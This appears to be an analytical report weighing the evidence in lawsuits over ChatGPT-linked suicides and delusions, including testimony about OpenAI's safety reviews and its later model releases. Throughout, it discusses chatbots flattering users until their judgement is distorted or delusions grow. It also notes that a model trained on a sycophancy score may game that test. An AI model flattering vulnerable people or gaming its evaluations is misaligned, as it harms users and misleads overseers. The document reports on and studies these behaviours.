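A California jury would ask whether OpenAI's conduct, or a defect in its product, was a "substantial factor" in causing a death. The state's standard jury instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat his parents' case by themselves.

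Conduct is ordinarily not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The comparison is with a safer ChatGPT, not a world without chatbots. The Raines therefore need to persuade a jury that Adam would probably have lived if OpenAI had designed or tested the product properly.

In negligence cases, California courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's independent act unless the defendant's wrong left the person unable to control the impulse. They have been more willing to hold defendants liable when the wrong was intentional, which may be one reason the Raines amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct.

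Scientists usually study groups. They compare how often a harm occurs among people exposed to something and among similar people who were not, and they call the ratio the relative risk. Under simple assumptions,

share of exposed cases due to the exposure = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

If sycophantic replies raised the risk of suicide by half (a relative risk of 1.5), they would account for a third of the suicides among people who received them. That would be a public-health disaster, but without further evidence about a particular death, it would still be more likely than not that the replies made no difference. They would account for more than half of these deaths only if the relative risk were above 2.

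Chat logs can greatly raise or lower that estimate, which is why the plaintiffs rely on them. A jury could reasonably find for or against a particular family regardless of whether chatbots help more people than they hurt.

Logs can be hard to interpret, however. Charbel Habib is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, who had written on the back of a painting, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN." According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib said that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The match suggests that the conversations stayed with Mathias, but it doesn't show whether he or the chatbot introduced the idea, or whether it had anything to do with his death.

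### What OpenAI's weekly estimates measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated the share of weekly users who show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. The last column applies those rates to 800 million weekly users, as eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* did for the first two rows.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of users |
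|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Adding up the last column would overcount people, because some show more than one sign. OpenAI also warned that its detection system produces false positives, which matter a great deal when what it detects is rare. Suppose one user in a thousand is planning suicide, and the system detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.06 percent of everyone else. It would then flag about 0.15 percent of users, and two in five of those flags would be mistakes. The system could also miss people who say little about how they feel, so the true number might be higher.

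Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT had raised anyone's risk. Crisis lines get many calls from suicidal people without having made them suicidal. Any service with 800 million weekly users will have many who are in distress, and some may tell a chatbot what they would tell nobody else. OpenAI's percentages could be the same whether ChatGPT had made these people worse, made them better or had no effect. To find out, a researcher would need the rate among similar people who did not use ChatGPT, or who used a less sycophantic version.

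Laura Reiley, whose daughter Sophie died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, told WKBW that nobody can know whether Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person if she hadn't had the chatbot.

OpenAI's post is better evidence about the quality of GPT-4o's replies. Clinicians compared GPT-4o's answers in difficult conversations with those of the updated GPT-5. They found 39 percent fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 on severe mental-health symptoms, across 677 responses, and 42 percent fewer on emotional reliance, across 507. The clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, and OpenAI had picked conversations likely to go wrong. Still, the results help plaintiffs who must show that a safer ChatGPT was possible. They don't show whether OpenAI could have built it in 2024, or whether better replies would have saved anyone.

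### What flattery does to people's judgement

The most rigorous evidence of harm comes from three experiments that Cheng and colleagues ran with 2,405 US adults. They randomly assigned people to receive a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply, so they could be fairly sure that the replies caused the differences they found.

In two of the experiments, with about 800 people each, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people would blame them, then read one reply. Those who read the sycophantic reply rated themselves 62 percent more in the right in one experiment and 43 percent more in the other. They were also 28 and 21 percent less willing, respectively, to apologise or otherwise make amends. Neither giving the reply a friendly, human tone nor telling people that a person had written it significantly changed these results.

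In the third experiment, which was closer to real life, another 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Those who used it ended up 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. These differences were about one point and half a point on the seven-point scales.

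Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. Conlon and Schwardmann found a slight effect in the opposite direction when people discussed decisions the researchers had set. People may welcome flattery more when they are discussing their own quarrels.

These experiments dealt with situations much less serious than suicide. In their earlier draft, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid upsetting people. Straight after one conversation, they asked people what they would do, but they didn't measure what people did later. They also compared two kinds of chatbot, so they can't tell whether the sycophantic one left people worse off than consulting nothing. But if eight rounds of agreement can shift an ordinary adult by a full point on a seven-point scale, it is reasonable to worry about months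 of agreement with someone who is ill, though the effect may wear off within a day.

### Delusional spirals

Researchers have mostly had to study delusions through people who were already hurt. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say that AI has caused them emotional harm. One participant came to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. The researchers read every transcript, and journalists had already confirmed the real-world events for some participants.

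The logs are strong evidence of what people and chatbots wrote to each other, but weak evidence that the chatbots caused harm, because the researchers selected people who blamed a chatbot and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. A clinical case series, in which doctors describe every patient who meets a fixed definition, would add diagnoses, medical histories, drug use and the date of the first symptoms. The dates matter most, because if delusions began before the intensive chatting, the chatbot can't have started them, though it could have made them worse.

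*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases of what people call "AI psychosis". The paper also cites at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases. Because the group collects cases that people bring to it, this evidence can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, and it doesn't establish that chatbots caused the deaths.

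The paper's main contribution is a mathematical model of how a sycophantic chatbot could lead even a perfectly rational person into a false belief. A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows the idea. Someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that they have made a great scientific discovery and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot produces ten pieces of supporting evidence. The user takes the chatbot to be impartial, and so treats each piece as twice as probable if the discovery is real. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to

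(1 / 99) × 2^10 ≈ 10.3

or about 91 percent. But if the chatbot would have found ten supporting points for any idea at all, they were worth nothing and the belief should have stayed at 1 percent. Forcing the chatbot to be truthful, one of the remedies that the researchers consider, would not help in this example, because every point could be true and the chatbot could simply leave out those on the other side.

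This makes it credible that sycophancy can cause delusions in people with no history of mental illness. But a mathematical model can't show how often that happens, and this one leaves out the friends, doctors and doubts that real users have.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current chatbots continue conversations taken from real spirals. It split transcripts from 18 users, who may overlap with the 19 in the earlier study, into 677 conversation histories covering 12,591 turns. It then checked the chatbots' replies for 16 kinds of behaviour associated with spirals, using the original chatbots' replies as a baseline. Current models still show such behaviours. This is a useful warning, and the test is harder than a fresh conversation because each model inherits a history in which a chatbot has already been agreeing. But the study measured what chatbots write, not harm to users, because no users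 took part in the continued conversations.

### What a causal study would need

A convincing study would compare similar people who used different chatbots, follow them for months, and count serious outcomes such as hospital admissions or suicide attempts rather than bad replies. It would also have to record people's mental health before they began using the chatbot, to establish whether heavy use came before or after the distress.

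Random assignment would solve the problem, but no ethics board would let researchers give suicidal people a chatbot designed to agree with them. But OpenAI has already assigned users to different versions of the model in A/B tests, including one before the April 2025 update. It could check whether users who got the more sycophantic version later showed more signs of crisis.

Such a comparison needs a lot of people because the outcomes are rare. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a rough rule is

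people needed in each group ≈ 7.8 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the outcome in the two groups. To detect a rise in weekly signs of suicidal planning from 0.15 to 0.18 percent, OpenAI would need about 286,000 users in each group, which is easy for a company of its size. To detect an equally large proportional rise in deaths, from 1 to 1.2 per 100,000 over a month, it would need about 43 million in each. It would also need a lawful way to find out who had died, since a user who goes silent may only have switched to another app.

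Researchers could learn more from a small sample by comparing each person with themselves. For people who had a crisis on a known date, they would check whether the chatbot's replies were more sycophantic in the preceding days than in an ordinary week. This controls for fixed differences between people, such as childhood history or a long-standing illness. But a person who was getting worse may have written darker messages, which could have drawn different replies, so the researchers would also have to compare replies to similar messages.

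OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, which allows another comparison. If GPT-4o was harming people, crises should have fallen more among its heaviest users than among light users after the switch. Researchers would have to allow for people who kept using GPT-4o, and for the publicity around the Raines' lawsuit, which began the same month and may have changed how people talked to ChatGPT about suicide.

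## What have sworn testimony and internal documents added?

Witnesses under oath have given good evidence that OpenAI's system for approving releases was unreliable in 2023, and some evidence that Altman misreported its decisions to colleagues. They have not shown who decided how long to test GPT-4o. Nearly all of the public testimony comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a 2026 trial about whether the company betrayed its charitable purpose. The testimony about safety reviews concerns two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

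### What an oath adds

Lying under oath in a US federal case is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, a much harsher penalty than a lawyer risks by signing an overconfident complaint. Opposing lawyers can also ask witnesses how they know something and what they stand to gain. Discovery can add messages that staff wrote before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit, when they had less reason to slant their accounts.

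But the threat of prison only deters witnesses from lying. A witness who sincerely repeats a colleague's mistake commits no crime, so it matters a great deal whether they saw the events themselves.

### A verdict about dates

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in February 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business that enriched insiders. He wanted US$150 billion in damages, and The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* notes that he could also gain by hampering a competitor to his company xAI. OpenAI argued that hampering a competitor was the main purpose of the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

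Safety was a side issue in the Musk v. Altman trial. Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. Musk's lawyers raised safety reviews to argue that OpenAI had strayed from its mission and that its non-profit board could not control Altman.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had argued that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up its for-profit arm in 2019, according to Schrager's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. The jury's role was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its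 decision and dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) reported that she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, meaning its finding on timing. The court did not decide whether the witnesses had described OpenAI's safety reviews correctly.

### Which model did each witness discuss?

OpenAI and Microsoft created the Deployment Safety Board, which is separate from OpenAI's board of directors, to review potentially risky models before release. Four people who had worked at OpenAI or sat on its board of directors gave evidence about the safety board.

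| Witness | Model | Evidence about safety review | How they knew | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati, former chief technology officer | One GPT model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo | Altman wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had said it needed no review | Spoke to both Altman and Jason Kwon, who had joined as general counsel | Founded a rival AI company |
| Helen Toner, former director | GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without approval, and GPT-4 Turbo came out without review | Sat on the board of directors, which did not run releases | Voted to remove Altman and left after his return |
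| Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist | GPT-4 Turbo | Did not know whether the safety board had reviewed it | Heard about the dispute from Murati | Still has a financial stake in OpenAI, and started another AI company |
| Rosie Campbell, former safety employee | GPT-4 | Microsoft used it in India before the safety board had reviewed it | Worked on AI safety at OpenAI | Left when OpenAI dissolved her team |

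This material can show how OpenAI's leaders had treated safety reviews before, which makes the allegations about GPT-4o somewhat more or less believable, but none of it is evidence about GPT-4o itself.

### GPT-4 Turbo

Murati gave the most useful testimony, in a recorded deposition. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She checked with Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's, and had the board review the model as a precaution.

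Peters does not name the model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that the New Yorker identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023.

This is first-hand evidence from a senior manager who was testifying under threat of perjury, as Futurism's *Under Oath* points out. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered, "No." Her answer is strong evidence that what Altman told her was wrong, but weaker evidence that he knew it, because he could have misunderstood Kwon.

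Toner remembered the outcome differently, testifying in her deposition that GPT-4 Turbo came out without a review by the safety board and that Altman had told the directors it did not need one, according to Local News Matters (2026). If Murati and Toner meant the same model, their accounts conflict, unless the review took place after the release. Murati is the better witness because she says she personally made sure the review happened, whereas Toner was a director and testified, "I was used to the board not being informed about things." The safety board's records would show whether and when it reviewed the model.

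Sutskever knew of the same events only secondhand, so he isn't a third witness to them. In autumn 2023 he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, one section of which accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioning him about it on 1 October 2025. He said that the screenshots in that section had all come from Murati, that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter, and that he did not know whether the safety board had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. He had thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but only "through secondhand knowledge", and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this."

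The memo therefore adds no independent support to Murati's account. It also doesn't deserve the special trust that some internal documents do, because Sutskever wrote it for directors who were discussing Altman's conduct, and he wanted them to fire Altman. The messages in the screenshots are better evidence, since the people who wrote them were presumably doing their jobs at the time rather than building a case against him.

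Musk's lawyers also asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on how non-profits should run, for an opinion on the episode. Schizer said that a non-profit's board could not accept a chief executive releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely telling others that it needed none, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he had not witnessed the events. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, had told him which facts to assume, and Murati's testimony contradicts one of them. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

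If Murati is right, the safety step took place, but only because she checked what she had been told, so this was a near miss rather than an override. If Toner is right, OpenAI released a model without a step that its own process called for. But nobody appears to have testified that a deadline or a competitor was the reason. GPT-4 Turbo was a cheaper, faster version of a model already on sale, so someone at OpenAI may honestly have thought a new review was unnecessary.

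### GPT-4 in India

The dispute over GPT-4 is about a Microsoft test. Campbell testified that Microsoft deployed a version of the model in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not consider the deployment a huge risk in itself, but that it was one of the red flags that led directors to fire Altman in November 2023.

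This is better evidence that the approval system was weak than that OpenAI's leaders overrode it, since Microsoft went ahead without approval. What Altman told the directors does reflect on him. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of press reporting, not testimony, he failed to tell them about the trial in India. It also says that in the winter of 2022 he told them the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

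Toner also testified that the directors "did not know about it beforehand" when GPT-4 came out. If Altman had discussed the model's enhancements with them that winter, they must have known about the model itself, so she was probably referring to the timing or terms of its release.

Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Toner said that the safety board's procedures became "less slapdash" while she was a director, though she worried about their "fragility". OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months. It had also added the Preparedness Framework and the Safety Advisory Group by the time it launched GPT-4o. A failure at the older board in 2023 is therefore only a rough guide to what happened in May 2024.

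### Honesty and safety testing

Much of the testimony was about Altman's honesty in general. Sutskever said in court that he spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Tasha McCauley, another director who voted to fire Altman, testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Shivon Zilis, a former director who has four children with Musk, said several incidents had made her doubt Altman's candour. One involved a proposed deal to buy power from a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested, though both men had disclosed their interest and did not vote.

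Molo put these accusations to Altman on the stand, beginning with "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman replied, "I think so," and later said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," The Mendocino Voice reported. In those answers he denied the general charge but didn't explain what he told Murati about the lawyers.

A chief executive's honesty matters to safety because directors can't stop a dangerous launch if he falsely tells them that the reviewers have approved it. Toner said that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. But a manager who misleads colleagues about budgets or promotions may still give testers all the time they need. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". She wanted him to lead clearly and to stop undermining her. Her testimony is harder to dismiss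 as a rival's attack because she also criticised the directors for firing him, saying it had put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Sutskever was also asked in the deposition why he had left OpenAI in May 2024. He answered that he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company, and did not mention GPT-4o, rushed testing or a loss of trust. He had reasons to be tactful, since his stake in OpenAI had grown in value after he left and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he also confirmed that he had wanted Altman fired, which suggests he was not protecting his investment above all else. Unless other evidence emerges, his exit should no longer count as a protest against the GPT-4o launch.

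### Campbell's evidence of commercial pressure

Campbell's testimony is closest to the 2024 warning. She worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of very capable AI and how to reduce them. She said that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. When OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024, it offered members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do.

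Campbell's testimony supports the pressure claim and carries more weight than another anonymous complaint, because she gave it under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge it. It is also partly independent of Leike's thread, since she worked on a different team and described what she had seen herself. But Leike's warning had been famous for two years by the time she testified, and it may have influenced how she described the change.

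Campbell's cross-examination brought out two points in OpenAI's favour. The company's lawyers asked whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous amounts of computing power, which OpenAI gets through its deals with Microsoft. They were implying that selling products pays for the mission. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed that power but said the mission did not necessarily need it. She also rated OpenAI's approach to safety above that of Musk's xAI. That was a fair point against Musk, though OpenAI could be more careful than xAI and still put its launches before safety.

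### How the Lines complaint uses the trial

Lawyers suing over ChatGPT soon began to quote the testimony. For example, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* uses evidence about honesty and older models in its account of GPT-4o.

In their opening summary, Lines's lawyers repeat the familiar allegations about GPT-4o's testing and launch party, then immediately cite Sutskever's year of documenting lies and Murati's complaint that Altman created chaos. Sutskever had finished his memo about six months before the launch, and Murati was criticizing how Altman managed people, but a reader could easily conclude from this order that both were describing the launch.

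The lawyers do separate the models later on. They present GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo as a "pattern of bypassing safety review" that existed before GPT-4o, which is a legitimate use of the evidence. But they make the pattern look stronger than it is:

- They write that, according to Toner, Altman "decided to launch GPT-4 turbo" without review. The news report they cite describes Toner as saying that the model came out without review and that Altman told the directors it needed none. It does not say who made the decision.
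- They write that Altman lied to Murati about a model's safety review, but leave out that she made sure the review took place.
- They write that the board fired Altman "over safety concerns". The directors' public explanation was that he had not been consistently candid with them. Toner also cited his resistance to oversight. Some of what he allegedly hid concerned safety, so the description isn't baseless, but it is incomplete.
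- They name Sutskever first in the "exodus" that they say the rushed launch triggered, and do not mention the reason he gave under oath.

They also quote Musk's testimony that OpenAI's change from a non-profit had created a safety risk. Musk was suing for billions of dollars and owns a competitor, so he is among the trial's least useful witnesses on that question.

### The warning before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

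In one well-documented case, OpenAI's leaders decided not to alert Canadian police about a user, although some employees urged them to. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that about a dozen employees had discussed it. OpenAI said that it had banned the account, but that the conversations had not met its threshold for contacting the police, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the police after the shooting.

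Unlike the complaints about GPT-4o, this case involves a particular concern that reached the people in charge at a known time. But they were deciding whether to report a customer, not whether to release a product. A low threshold for reporting would send the police to the homes of many people who were writing fiction or venting, so a company that cared about its users could have set a high one. Nothing public suggests that a launch date or revenue target influenced the decision. The case raises serious questions about OpenAI's judgement, but it is weak evidence for the warning that products came before safety.

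### Who decided how long to test GPT-4o?

Nothing public yet shows who set the length of GPT-4o's testing or what objections they heard. No deposition or internal document from JCCP 5431 or the states' lawsuits appears to have become public by early December 2026. Most of the states' lawsuits were then less than two months old.

Murati was among the leaders who agreed on the fallback plan for the launch, so the plaintiffs' lawyers could ask her who chose 13 May, whether anyone requested a later date, and whether Altman knew of the request. Lines alleges that OpenAI had originally scheduled the release for later in 2024, after rigorous testing, but cites no source. A project calendar from that spring would probably show whether this is true. The Safety Advisory Group's dated recommendation would show how long its members had to study the results.

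The Musk case suggests that such records may emerge slowly. Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman, and his lawyers had a copy. When Molo complained at the end of the deposition that he had never received it, Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's side had never asked for it.

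## Did OpenAI's conduct change after the rollback?

OpenAI's testing improved a great deal after the rollback, and by its own measurements its next main model flattered people much less. Whether its decisions changed is less clear. OpenAI has since launched three models that did somewhat worse than their predecessors on tests involving vulnerable users, and in August 2025 it restored GPT-4o within a day of removing it because paying customers wanted it back. It had a respectable reason each time, so these decisions support the pressure claim but only weakly support the override claim.

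### What each explanation predicts

If inadequate tests caused the April 2025 failure, better tests should have largely fixed the problem, but if commercial priorities caused it, OpenAI would probably have made similar choices again whenever safety threatened growth.

These predictions overlap. After a weekend of public ridicule, flattery was bad for business, so even a company that cared only about growth would have adopted an inexpensive test for it and trained its models to pass. Even a careful company will launch some models with slightly worse safety results, because a new model rarely improves on everything at once. The most useful cases are those in which users' wishes conflicted with the safety evidence and OpenAI had to give something up. Even then, outsiders see every launch that OpenAI allowed but may never hear of one it stopped, which makes its record look worse than it is.

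### The promises of May 2025

| Promise | What OpenAI did later | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Published scores for GPT-5, but none in its safety reports on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant or GPT-5.5 Instant | Yes for GPT-5, unclear since |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | Launched three models with some worse results, without publishing a pass mark | Unclear |
| Run an opt-in "alpha" test before some launches | Mentioned none in its model release notes up to August 2026 | No public sign of it |
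| Announce small updates and explain their known limitations | Announced many changes of tone, usually without limitations | Partly |
| Give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction | Did not publish how it weights feedback | Unclear |

The sycophancy test is the clearest success. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores for models' replies in conversations resembling real use, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. OpenAI had withdrawn the worst version of GPT-4o, but more than three months after the rollback, GPT-4o was still producing sycophantic replies three to four times as often as GPT-5.

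OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. A model trained this way may learn what raises the score, as Adler had feared, and do better on the test than in ordinary use. The A/B figures are more convincing because they come from real conversations, but OpenAI called them preliminary and did not publish the underlying rates.

In independent tests, OpenAI's newer models responded to delusions better than GPT-4o did, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear improvement across the industry on everyday decisions.

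Since GPT-5, OpenAI's reports on its everyday chat models have covered emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm instead of sycophancy. Those subjects are closer to what the lawsuits allege, but a model could pass all three tests and still praise a bad business plan. OpenAI stopped publishing the sycophancy score just as it began making its chatbot warmer, so outsiders can't tell whether the change brought back some of the flattery.

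OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that it now announces changes it might once have made quietly. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational, and in February it made the model's replies "more measured and grounded in tone". Neither note lists limitations. The 3 March note introducing GPT-5.3 Instant presents the model as a response to user feedback about tone and flow. It does not mention the worse safety results that OpenAI published in a separate document that day.

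Thirteen days later, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", which tempts people to keep chatting. OpenAI did not explain what caused the phrasing. If it came from training on users' reactions, it was a smaller version of the April 2025 problem, though OpenAI corrected this one without a scandal.

OpenAI's conduct in June 2025 was more encouraging. It released an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to improve the length of replies, then withdrew it less than a week later because automated monitoring had detected more replies that might break OpenAI's content rules. OpenAI had still released a faulty model, but this time its own monitoring prompted the withdrawal.

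### Three launches with worse results

OpenAI promised to block a release if indirect measurements or testers' judgement weighed against it, even if its A/B results were good. Three later launches tested that promise. The percentages below are the shares of replies that OpenAI's grading model classified as safe.

| New model | Test | Previous model | New model's score | What OpenAI found in early use |
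|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health | 94.4% | 88.3% | A slight improvement, with low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance | 98.6% | 94.5% | A decline, with low confidence |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm | 92.3% | 89.5% | No increase in undesirable replies |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Emotional reliance, in simulated conversations | 99.5% | 96.3% | No increase in undesirable replies |

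GPT-5.1 Instant is the closest parallel to the April 2025 update. OpenAI announced that its most-used model was now "warmer by default and more conversational". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), unsafe replies in the emotional-reliance test had risen from 1.4 to 5.5 percent, and early use also suggested that the model had become less safe in this area. OpenAI launched it anyway and said it was investigating.

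But this time the company had a test for the problem and published the bad result on launch day. The new model also did much better than the August 2025 version, which scored 68.8 percent on emotional reliance and 25.1 percent on mental health in the same comparison. The test conversations were deliberately difficult. They were typically very long, with bad replies from older models already in them. A careful company could have decided that 94.5 percent was good enough.

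With GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI faced the kind of conflict it had described in its promise. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm, in both fixed conversations and longer simulated ones, but better on emotional reliance. OpenAI said that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. Those trials are better evidence than the thumbs-up ratings of April 2025 because they measured safety instead of approval.

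The trial is still weak evidence because such replies are rare, and OpenAI had warned in November that its trials were too small to measure them precisely. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or plans. If the old model mishandled 5 percent of those, a trial with a million messages would contain about 25 bad replies. If the new model were a third worse, roughly the difference in the fixed test, there would be about 33. Counts that small vary by five or six through chance, so the trial could easily miss the change.

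The case of GPT-5.5 Instant is weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the drop in the model's emotional reliance score as not statistically significant, so the model may have been no worse on that measure. Only the drops in its scores for gore and sexual content were statistically significant.

None of the three reports gives a score below which OpenAI would have stopped the launch, so readers can't tell whether the company weighed a small decline and accepted it or would have accepted almost any decline. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than the company's previous flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI also required Astra to pass alignment tests before most staff could use it for coding, so the company does now use tests of behaviour to hold a model back. However, it introduced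 these tests after a security incident, to stop the model from taking harmful actions by itself.

### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got the model back.

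OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o for paying customers is the best evidence that commercial priorities still mattered. The company had just published a test in which GPT-4o scored almost three times worse than GPT-5 for sycophancy, so it knew which model flattered people more.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had told it they needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Techzine reported that Altman also gave a "heartbreaking" reason for people's attachment, which was that some users said nobody had ever supported them before. Taking the chatbot away overnight could hurt the people a safety team would worry about. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that AI companies should give people at least several months to leave an old model, unless it poses a risk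 of catastrophic harm. A company that cared about its users could have made the same decision by following that advice.

By early October, OpenAI was also automatically sending conversations that showed acute distress to a GPT-5 model, even if the user had chosen an older one. Someone in crisis who had selected GPT-4o should therefore have received answers from a safer model, if the system detected the distress.

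Nobody has produced a safety objection that OpenAI's leaders rejected when they brought GPT-4o back, so its return does not count as an override. The Decoder reports that most of the delusion cases the Human Line Project has collected involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for more than a year, so it would appear in most cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after users complained that it was too formal, adding small touches such as "Good question", and said that internal tests had shown no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. OpenAI had failed to check for sycophancy before making its chatbot friendlier in April.

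Even so, the company had no tests for emotional reliance or mental health that August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that by October the company had built them and fixed most of the failures they revealed. This is the strongest evidence for the measurement explanation, because a serious problem went unnoticed until OpenAI tested for it, and the problem shrank quickly afterward.

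### The "code red"

The Associated Press (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman sent staff a memo on 1 December 2025 declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. He wanted better speed, reliability and personalization, and was prepared to delay other products. Google had released Gemini 3 the month before. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the alert would help the company "focus" and promised "a really exciting series" of releases.

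The memo directly supports the claim about competitive pressure, since the chief executive changed what staff worked on in response to competition. It does not show that anyone shortened a safety test. Postponing other products could even have left more people to work on ChatGPT's reliability.

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI launched that December, is also evidence against the idea that the company sacrificed safety in the rush. The Instant version later scored 92.3 percent on self-harm safety, up from 87.4 percent for GPT-5.1 Instant. But OpenAI published that comparison in March 2026 using the latest version of each model, and it had updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February, so the version it released during the code red may have scored differently.

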